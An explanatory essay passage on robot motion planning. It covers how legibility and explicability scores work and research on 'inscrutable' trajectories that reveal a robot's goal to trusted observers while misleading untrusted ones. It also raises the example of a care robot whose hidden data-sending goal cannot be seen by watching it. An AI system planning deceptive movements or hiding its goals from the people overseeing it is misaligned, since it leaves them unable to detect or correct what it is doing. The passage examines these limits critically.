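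Explicable planning weakens this kind of evidence because it discourages the unexpected behavior from which an observer could have inferred that the robot had a different goal. A robot that plans without regard to observers may look odd more often, but its odd behavior is more informative about its goal.

The same pressure can affect a robot with nothing to hide. In *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024), a simulated robot has to reach goal B, but the observer initially thinks there is a 70% chance it is heading for goal A. The more weight the robot gives to being predictable, the more closely its path follows the observer's mistaken expectation. With too much weight, turning toward B incurs a higher penalty at every step, and the robot never completes its task. The designers know it has failed, but an observer who thought it was heading for A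 would have seen little to correct that belief.

Legibility is about revealing goals, but a legibility score depends on a list of possible goals that the designer supplies, and the company's interest in visitors would not be on it. The score also relies on the robot program's estimate of what the observer believes. Persiani and Hellström consider it an advantage that a human commander doesn't have to provide any input for this estimate. That saves time in a rescue, but it also gives the commander no say in which goals the robot makes clear.

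A program that can calculate how much a movement reveals about a robot's goal can also search for movements that reveal little. Chakraborti and colleagues describe hiding a goal as the inverse of legibility, because the planner leaves observers with as many possible goals as it can instead of as few. This can have respectable uses, such as keeping onlookers from learning which patient a hospital robot is visiting.

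In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) study a robot watched by both kinds of observer at once. Each observer sees only part of the area and is assigned a number from −1 to 1 for how much the robot should trust them. All observers infer the goal as Dragan and Srinivasa described. The researchers define illegibility as 1 minus legibility. The robot looks for a path that is legible to trusted observers and illegible to the others.

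In simulations without human participants, their program could often mislead the untrusted observer while keeping the path clear to the trusted one when the observers saw different parts of it. When one observer's view lay entirely inside another's, misleading the untrusted observer also made the path less clear to the trusted one. The program must be told in advance what each observer can see and which observers are trusted. The simulated observers also don't move, talk to each other or learn from experience, whereas people in a building may do all three. Yammanuru and colleagues note that an observer who sees the same deceptive movement repeatedly may learn to recognise it.

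Even with these restrictions, someone who finds a robot's movement perfectly clear can't tell from the movement whether the program has classed them as a person to inform or to mislead. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss deception alongside explanation in their book, since both depend on a model of what people believe. They argue that AI systems should understand people's mental models but not exploit them with intent to cause harm. Watching a robot carry out an expected plan doesn't show whether its designers have met this demand.

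People can learn more about a robot's goals if they do more than watch it. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that all the research in their survey assumed a passive observer, and they suggest studying observers who can move to a better viewpoint or intervene. An engineer can also inspect a classical planner and read its goal, though a neural network has no written goal to read. In the case of the care robot, the resident would learn more from a check of what data the camera sends to the company than from watching the robot bring tea for another year.
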